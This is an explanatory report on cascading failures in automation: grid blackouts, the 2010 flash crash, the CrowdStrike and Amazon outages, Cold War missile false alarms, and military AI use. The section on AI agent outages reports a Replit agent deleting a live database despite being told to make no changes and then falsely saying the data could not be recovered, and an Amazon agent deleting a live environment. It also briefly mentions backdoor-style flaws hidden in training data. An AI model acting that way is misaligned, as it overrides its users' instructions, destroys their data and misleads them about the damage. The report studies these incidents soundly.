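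Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force reports cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States. Using death records, Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

### The share-price crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

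At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the company, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

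High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs hold few contracts at a time and were rapidly selling them on to each other. In one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Every 10,000 contracts traded this way raised the selling program's target by 900.

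At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price steadied. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The program therefore did much less harm once buyers had returned.

The trouble had already reached individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so much. While people at those firms decided whether it was safe to restart the systems, there were so few real offers that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points during the day but closed only 348 down, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports.

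The selling program's share of the blame is still disputed. According to regulators' figures quoted by Mother Jones (2010), among investors taking longer-term positions in the 13 minutes before the halt, sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts or more and buyers bought about 50,000. The program made about 35,000 of the sales, so sales and purchases would have been roughly equal without it, unless falling prices caused some of the other sales. *The Flash Crash*, which uses records of every trade in the contract, finds that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved much as they had on the three days before. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry found the official explanation unconvincing.

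The regulators' inquiry took five months and had nearly complete data, but it also missed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His trading may have contributed to the crash, but its role remains uncertain.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

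Excessive voltage caused the blackout of 28 April 2025. Voltage on a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which lightly loaded lines produce and heavily loaded lines absorb. If a grid produces more reactive power than it absorbs, the voltage rises.

Half an hour before the collapse, power flows across Spain began to swing back and forth. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the first episode, at 12:03, to faulty controls at a solar plant. A second, between Iberia and eastern Europe, began at 12:19. Operators calmed the swings with two standard measures, reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures also left each line carrying less current, so the voltage rose.

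Spain's grid has large coils, called shunt reactors, that absorb reactive power. Operators had switched some off because voltage was low during the swings. About 58% of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and ran out of time.

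Small generators, including rooftop solar panels, began to disconnect at about that moment. The larger losses followed within seconds:

- 12:32:57. A transformer in Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation.
- 12:33:16. Plants in Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected.
- 12:33:17. Another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
- 12:33:19. Iberia began to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started.
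- 12:33:21. The ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Many plants had protection that disconnected them when the voltage rose too high. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered more. Some protection settings were stricter than the rules allowed. The rules also left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which plants could disconnect, because Spain permits up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal.

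Load shedding then made the problem worse. It cuts off some customers when generation falls short, which usually stops a blackout from spreading. But those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage again and caused more generators to disconnect. According to Bialek, less than a minute and a half passed between the first plant trip and total collapse. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and overruled the safeguards in that time.

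Even so, more automation in the right places would probably have helped. Automatic coils would have reacted faster than people. Spain required most of its wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they couldn't respond to voltage. Portugal and several other countries already required such plants to respond. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

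Power returned to Portugal at 00:22 the next morning, according to Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's national grid, says it had re-energised every substation by 04:00 and restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. At least seven people died as an indirect result of the blackout, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

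Investigators still don't know why many of the smaller plants disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel received data from Portugal and France on time but had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends its customers' computers frequent updates that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024, it sent one that crashed Windows. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the update referred to 21 items of data, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing item, the computer crashed, and it usually crashed again when restarted. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update, and the company had not tried it on a small group of customers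 first.

Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Engineers withdrew it after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Somebody had to start each of these in a special mode and delete one file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

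This was a common-mode failure, because every customer accepted the same update directly from CrowdStrike. Some effects then cascaded within organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because the software that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the changes. Its main competitors recovered sooner.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, failed in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. The failure began with an error in the service's automation and then cascaded. Amazon traced the error to DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on.

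Computers find DynamoDB through a list of network addresses, and automated software keeps this list up to date. For safety, three copies of the updating program run independently. That night one copy was running unusually slowly and replaced the current list with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting old lists, then deleted the one that had just come into use. The deletion left DynamoDB without an address at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and it left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

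Engineers identified the cause at 12:38 a.m. and manually restored the addresses by 2:25. But the system that manages Amazon's physical servers depended on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited new requests and restarted parts of the system until the queue cleared.

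A separate safeguard made the outage worse by taking working servers out of service. It relied on automatic checks, which new servers failed because their network settings had not yet arrived. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Most services were normal again soon after 2 p.m., more than 14 hours after the first failure. Amazon then switched off the address-updating software worldwide until it could correct the flaw.

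As with Sagan's bomber over Thule, the backups created a new way to fail. The failure required at least two copies of the program, one deleting a list while a slower one was putting it into use. With a single copy, though, nothing would have taken over if it had stopped.

### How long people had to act

| Failure | Warning before the fastest phase | Fastest phase | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 1 hour 52 minutes | 6 minutes | Up to 4 days, longer in Ontario |
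| US share prices, 2010 | 13 minutes | Seconds to minutes | About 20 minutes for most prices |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 30 minutes | Under 90 seconds | Up to about 16 hours |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Up to 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99% |
| Amazon, 2025 | None | Seconds | More than 14 hours |

The blackouts came with the most warning, but nobody used it well enough. Operators in Ohio lacked the information they needed, while operators in Spain had much of it but were dealing with a different problem. CrowdStrike and Amazon could have prevented their failures only before the update or the software went into use.

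Recovery was quickest in the stock market, where nothing physical had broken and traders only had to start buying again, and slowest where people had to visit machines one by one. Whether somebody can repair the machines remotely therefore predicts how long a failure will last better than the number of machines does.

### How often automation needs rescuing

Individual disasters are a poor guide to how automation usually behaves. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) studied a larger sample from the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. She searched for terms such as "automated" and "load balancing", found 459 reports, and kept 189 after reading and sorting them. People had to step in to resolve 75% of these incidents.

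Automation contributed to the failure in some reports. In others it detected the problem, hindered the repair or helped with the solution, so the 75% figure is not the share of incidents that automation caused.

It also does not mean that automation fails three times out of four, because companies rarely write a public report about a fault that their software corrected in a few seconds. Suppose automation handles 990 out of 1,000 faults without anyone noticing, and the company reports the other ten. If people have to resolve eight of those ten, they step in for 80% of the reported faults but only 0.8% of all faults. A company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment may also publish little. Power companies and stock exchanges have less choice about what to disclose after a major failure, which is one reason the best evidence comes from official inquiries.

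The finding is still useful for planning because it concerns the faults that automation doesn't handle. Nash connects it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to monitor the system, and that fixing a failure may take more knowledge than running the system normally. An operator who takes over only a few times a year gets little practice at this harder work.

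### Where AI decides and where it advises

The relays, trading programs and address-updating software in the five failures all followed rules that people had written, and none of the failures depended on machine learning. AI is now taking over some of this work, but there are few reliable counts of how much, and companies use the term "AI" for everything from a sales forecast to a program that opens valves.

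In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose how to divide work between people and automation in essential services. Automation would act alone where people are too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. People would supervise routine operation and maintenance, approve each step when a company restores a failed service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. The paper gives no figures for how organisations divide this work now.

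Power grids use machine learning mostly for forecasting. Great Britain's grid operator, for example, uses it to predict solar output. Protective relays, which make the fastest decisions, generally still follow fixed rules. Automation goes further with large batteries, where Tesla's Autobidder software decides when to buy or sell power and submits the bids itself.

A forecast can also become a delegated decision, even if nobody intended it, when other software uses it to schedule power stations without human approval. Thapa and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which an attacker corrupts a demand forecast, the grid operator schedules the wrong generation, and relays react to the resulting strain. They do not report that this has happened.

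Factories and data centres provide clearer examples of direct control. In 2016 Google began using an AI system to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, which operators then applied. In 2018 it announced that the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a separate local system checked against safety limits. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa used a machine-learning controller to run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant's owner later adopted it permanently. Both systems worked within narrow limits on equipment that engineers understood well.

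Trading firms gave programs direct control decades ago, but learned systems in finance usually have limited independence. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covers lending, insurance and fraud detection as well as trading, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then. It also found signs of monoculture, with three suppliers accounting for 44% of the outside model providers that firms named.

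In cloud maintenance, older automation moves work between servers and replaces failed ones without human approval. AI agents can also write code, diagnose a fault or change a running system, if an engineer gives them permission. That permission lets an agent control the system instead of only advising on it, and it can be a single setting that few people outside the team know about.

### Outages involving AI agents

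In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. It also generated messages that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones so that an agent working on one could not reach the other.

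A case at Amazon is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed user error, saying that an engineer's access permissions were too broad and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon then required a second person to review access to live systems.

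Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, since the agent chose to delete a live system and broad permissions allowed it to. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated, though engineers have made the same mistake without AI.

Both incidents were much smaller than Amazon's October outage, which ordinary automation caused. They are evidence that agents with real permissions can take destructive actions, but not that one agent's mistake spreads to many organisations. Two cases are too few to give an accident rate, especially as outsiders don't know how many similar tasks agents complete without trouble. An outside inquiry would be more convincing than accounts from companies, which have reasons to blame human error, or from critics, who have reasons to blame AI.

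### What AI adds to older risks

In an August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, distinguish between old risks that carry over to AI and those that AI worsens or changes. Long before AI, failures spread from one essential service to another, and services depended on shared suppliers. They identify three main changes.

AI makes the hidden links between organisations with a shared supplier harder to trace. CrowdStrike's customers already had such links through ordinary software, but AI adds more layers that a customer can't inspect, such as the training data and the documents a model retrieves. An attacker can hide a flaw in one of these layers that normal tests miss and that takes effect only under particular conditions. Staff may also use public AI tools without permission, which creates links that even their own company doesn't know about.

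AI could also make protection less predictable. Thapa and colleagues warn that several AI systems protecting nearby equipment could reinforce a disturbance by reacting to each other. Spain's load shedding also reinforced a disturbance, but it followed simple, fixed rules that engineers could read to reconstruct why it failed. A learned system might handle an unfamiliar overvoltage better, or it might respond in a way that nobody had tested.

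The third change is speed. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 both ended too fast for anyone to respond, and neither involved AI. So the review overstates the difference when it says that physical failures spread over hours and give operators time to respond, while AI-driven ones could spread at the pace of automation. Operators had time to respond only in the slower phase beforehand, when trees were bringing down lines in Ohio and the voltage was climbing in Spain. AI would do the most damage if it shortened that phase, for example by rescheduling a whole region's power stations every few seconds based on a wrong forecast. It could instead prevent a blackout by detecting the danger during that phase and alerting the operators.

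AI may also make failures harder to investigate. The experts who studied the Iberian blackout struggled to get records from several companies, even though the equipment was fairly conventional. After a failure involving AI, investigators would also need the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it used and the permissions it had. Much of this may belong to a foreign supplier that may already have replaced the model.

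## The record of military automation

Officers who watch for missiles have to judge a warning before any damage is visible, and for a few minutes an equipment fault can look just like an attack. Declassified papers and official inquiries document several of these false alarms from beginning to end.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, collected missile warnings at a centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, radars tracked objects in flight, and NORAD's computers sent the results to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a software test entered the live system. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

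Defence secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*. Some sensor data bypassed NORAD and went straight to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Within about a minute, officers began to notice that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no attack. An emergency conference declared the warning false in less than six minutes, or in eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

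By then NORAD's computers in Colorado had sent the error to command centres in three countries, and ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ about the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that their crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown, who had the records but also had a reason to reassure the president, wrote that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

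The alarms of 1980 came from one faulty chip. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. On 28 May this produced false figures for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, and soon 200. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the timing. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. The Pentagon's display showed nothing unusual until twelve minutes after the first false reading, when it too showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

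NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because they received their data by another route, and nobody there could see what the computer was sending to everyone else. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives three reasons officers disbelieved the displays within minutes: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

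The duty officer at the Pentagon then called an emergency conference as a safeguard, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically started other preparations, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nobody was attacking. The alarm lasted about half an hour. NORAD then added software to catch the error and ran the same equipment again to find the cause. On 6 June the fault came back, the new software missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

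In both 1979 and 1980, sensor data exposed the false alarm. Comparing the command posts' screens would have helped only in 1980, when a random fault gave each post different numbers. In 1979 all four screens showed the same convincing attack, so together they were no better evidence than one. Their agreement made the attack more believable because it did not look like a local fault.

Checking an alarm against sensor displays also required access to them. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a telephone call at three in the morning about an attack by 2,200 missiles. By his account, Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates dated this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that day's alarm. If the story is accurate,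 the false warning reached Brzezinski at home, where he had no sensor display to check it against, after officers at the command posts had begun to doubt it.

The error would probably have led to war only if Soviet forces had also reacted. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and raise their own alert. An official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, but would not promise that such a chain reaction was impossible. Soviet officers probably had little to react to, because the bombers never left the ground.

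### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on cloud tops for rocket engines. Screens at its control centre near Moscow showed one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system had flaws. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled radar operators telling him that they had registered no missiles.

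The radar check was weak evidence at first, because ground radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon, minutes after launch. Until then, the screens would have been empty in a real attack too. Petrov's main argument worked only because of the kind of fault he faced. An officer in Colorado who reasoned the same way in 1979 would have believed the alarm, because the test data that triggered it simulated a full-scale attack.

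Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a specialist website, questions the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, so he was not the only person who could doubt it. Podvig (2025) also describes Soviet control over the use of nuclear weapons as centralised from the start. But senior officers might have given a confirmed report from Petrov a lot of weight, because relations with the United States were very bad after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, engineers later rewrote the program to filter out the kind of reflections that had caused the alert.

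The Soviet Union also later built a system that relied on fewer people, called Perimeter, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. A few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the country's missiles. They could do this only under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A person still had to act, but would have had almost nobody left to consult.

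### Patriot and Aegis

Crews had much less time with the Patriot, which the US Army uses to shoot down missiles and aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes three "friendly fire" incidents involving the Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without hurting anyone. The shooting of the US Navy fighter followed about a week later. The three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's twelve engagements in the war.

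The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Friendly planes identify themselves by radio signals, but the system that should have protected the Tornado this way worked badly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote in 2005 that it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. Testers had also found that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but nobody corrected this or included it in crew training.

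These errors could spread in several ways. The weak identification system was a common-mode flaw because other batteries also relied on it. The false missile track in the Navy case may have come from an interaction between batteries, since Patriot radars close together could create "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The F-16 incident was a short cascade in which the machine's mistake led a person to fire. It ended only because the pilot's target could not shoot back. The deaths on 23 March did not prevent the next incident.

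In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The system's timing grew less accurate the longer it ran without a restart, whichever crew operated it. Engineers had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed that no crew would leave the computer running for so long.

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job to the Patriot, but on warships. Both systems can identify a target and fire without human input, or leave either step to people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and the Navy used this choice.

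| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement, the default in Army guidance of 2002 | Several sailors identify each contact, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills and fast reactions | Warnings that the equipment may be wrong |
| Worst accidents | 2003: two aircraft shot down, 3 dead | 1988: an airliner shot down, 290 dead |
| The machine's information | Wrong | Correct on altitude |
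| What people did | Trusted it | Misread or disbelieved it |

In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a soldier had to confirm the shot. The soldier confirmed the system's wrong identification, so a system that was officially only supporting the decision determined it in practice.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an attacking fighter. They fired two missiles at it about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but several crew members reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people failing to trust a machine that was right.

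Ding puts more of the blame on the display. It showed altitude but not whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on similar ships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of altitude change, without success. Another possible cause is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new tracking number and reused the old one for an American jet that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told about the descending jet. If this happened, the reuse of the number was partly why the crew rejected the system's correct data on the airliner.

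The mistake also spread from person to person. Scharre's argument that people rarely all make the same mistake applies poorly to crew members who share a display and hear each other's reports. The Navy's scepticism about its equipment also did not always favour caution. A 1991 training manual warned crews that identification signals might fail, but also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

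Each approach has had one large accident, which is not enough to rank them, especially as they faced different threats and the services have not published comparable records. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk.

### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly across the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died in the collision. Automation contributed to the accident, the US Navy's deadliest in four decades, although no machine chose the ship's course.

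About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's steering system to its backup mode. He often did this, partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions, but the mode removed built-in safeguards. It also let crew at different stations take control, and they became confused about who was controlling which propeller. The controls were on a touch screen, so sailors could not feel their positions as they could with levers. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this design had made the errors more likely. The crew were also exhausted and had too little training on the system.

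The error passed between stations on one bridge and then to one other ship, but other ships had the same design problem. Their crews told Navy investigators that they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder unintentionally. Until the accident, each crew had been dealing with the problem by itself. In a later survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred physical controls, which the Navy then decided to restore.

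Ding argues that the Patriot, Aegis and McCain accidents all originated in how the software was developed. Contractors built it to a fixed specification, and users saw it too late for major changes. He contrasts these cases with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, for which the US Air Force planned flights with software from its own programming unit, Kessel Run. When the surge in flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within twelve hours, with advice from users. However, the evacuation was a single 17-day operation, and overloaded planning software is less dangerous than a wrong order to fire.

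### Working safeguards or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the machine's error and took no irreversible step. Brown had written the year before that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Sagan and others find this too reassuring and think the alarms ended well partly because they happened at a good time.

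From January 1979 to June 1980, command posts held 147 conferences, about two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a conference at the next level, and none reached the top level, which would have included the president. The safe outcome of those four alarms is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each had a one in five chance of ending in disaster, there would have been a 41% chance of all four passing safely. The 147 smaller alarms are better evidence, because if each had carried even a 2% risk, there would have been only about a 5% chance of getting through all of them. But they happened in peacetime, and the risk in a crisis could be many times higher.

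Sagan points out that a false alarm could coincide with a real Soviet missile test. Soviet submarines caused one of the four serious alarms, on 15 March 1980, by launching four missiles in a training exercise. If NORAD's chip had failed during those few minutes, the sensors would have shown real launches too, and officers would have had less reason to dismiss the chip's false warnings. Such a coincidence is unlikely on any given day, but states may test weapons and raise alerts more often during a crisis.

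The sensors themselves could also be wrong. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wonders how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. A missile launched from so close would have left little time to check another sensor.

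The Vincennes case is the best evidence for the more pessimistic reading, although it did not involve nuclear weapons. A trained crew who expected an attack rejected their computer's correct altitude data, whereas the officers in 1979 and 1980 had rejected false warnings. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, saw a similar danger in the plans the United States adopted in the late 1970s to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way. He thought these plans weakened the older requirement to confirm the attack first.

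Officers caught the American false alarms partly because they had separate sensor data and a few minutes to look at it. The Patriot crews had only a faulty check and about a minute. So the record supports confidence in human judgement only where people have an independent source of information and time to use it. Delegating decisions to gain speed tends to take away that time, and combining all the data in one system can leave people without an independent source.

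After 1979 the Air Force built a separate test centre so that simulated attacks could not reach the live system, much as Replit separated its test and live databases 45 years later. NORAD also stopped formatting its line checks like real warnings. These repairs helped, but in 1985 GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* noted that false events had not stopped. Brown also worried that after enough false alarms, people might ignore a real one.

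### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public information about current use comes from officials who want to show that the systems work or campaigners who want to restrict them. Arab News collected several official claims in September 2026. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes as a campaigner for binding limits on autonomous weapons.

| Use | Grade of delegation | Speed or scale claimed | Source of the claim |
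|---|---|---|---|
| US targeting software in the Iran war | Decision support, with people making the final decision | Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander |
| Israeli target-generation systems in Gaza | Decision support on paper, possibly delegated in practice | From about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day | Press reports |
| Ukrainian analysis of drone video | Decision support | More than 50,000 video streams a month | Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister |
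| Ukrainian drones that continue without a radio link | A person picks the target, then the drone acts alone | No reliable figure; the main gain is resistance to jamming | Mostly manufacturers |

Cooper did not name the systems that US forces used against Iran. The best-known American one is the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps to identify targets. The "seconds" Cooper mentioned were for processing data, so they do not show how long a person spent on each decision. According to Hehir, the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war, which averages one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because many teams could have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war.

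During the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arab News reports at least 168 deaths, most of them children, while Hehir gives nearly 200. Hehir writes that most accounts blame human error, and cites the attack as an example of the danger of acting quickly on bad intelligence. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike, so the attack is not evidence for or against AI's involvement.

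In Gaza, Israeli forces have reportedly used several systems, including Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender. The systems search surveillance and communications data for possible targets, and some also recommend weapons and schedules. Output reportedly rose about 700-fold. The effect on human control depends on staffing. If ten analysts share a hundred targets in an eight-hour day, each target can get 48 minutes of one person's time, whereas a single analyst would have less than five minutes for each.

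The Israeli magazine +972 reported that checks on Lavender's suggestions were often cursory, and Hehir describes operators approving strikes within seconds. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts and says that analysts must examine each target independently. If the magazine is right, the military had in effect delegated decisions to the system, even if its procedures required independent review. An error in the system's data could then have caused many wrong strikes, a common-mode failure.

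The Ukrainian drones delegate only the last part of the flight to software. A pilot marks a target on a screen, and the drone follows it by camera, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack if the target turns out to be an ambulance. Because the drone acts alone so briefly, each mistake is small, but every drone with the same tracking software could make it, for example by locking on to the wrong vehicle in smoke. Manufacturers' claims do not establish how many drones at the front can finish an attack without a radio link.

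Shared software could expose armies, as well as drones, to the same flaw. NATO acquired its own version of the US military's Maven software in 2025, so a flaw common to both versions could in principle mislead American and allied headquarters at the same time. There is no public report of this happening, and the two versions may differ.

In a recent US Navy test, according to Hehir, a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain. Hehir does not say whether the cause was the boat's software, its radio link or a mistaken command. No other vessel was harmed. No armed opponent was present to misread the drone boat's movements, as one might be near a rival's coast.

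### What outsiders cannot observe

A photograph of a strike does not show whether software suggested the target, whether a person checked it, or how long the check took. Even the force that carried out the strike may not know. According to Hehir, when reporters or campaigners asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI. Without a record of each recommendation and what people did with it, nobody can calculate how often people overrule the software or how often the software is wrong.

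Near misses are even harder to count. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of how often its equipment produced false messages, though its staff guessed that this happened two or three times a year. As with AI agents in industry, outsiders don't know how many drone flights pass without trouble.

Official inquiries are also selective about causes. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times, but Ding found no mention of RCA, the company that built Aegis. Military officers usually write such reports, and he thinks they avoid blaming the senior officials who chose the equipment. Suppliers of AI models could escape attention in the same way.

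Even false alarms that eventually become public can stay secret for years. Petrov's 1983 alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, and the public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. With the same 32-year delay, a false alarm in 2026 could remain unknown until 2058.

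## Experiments on crisis decisions by AI models and the people they advise

Military records seldom show both what a system recommended and how a person responded. Experimenters can record both and run the same crisis many times. Most of their recent work uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because armed forces have begun testing them as advisers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes an American project, Thunderforge, meant to draft operation plans and simulate their likely results for commanders in the Pacific and Europe.

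No government proposes to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. A model used for decision support could still influence the decision by shaping the assessments and options that reach a leader.

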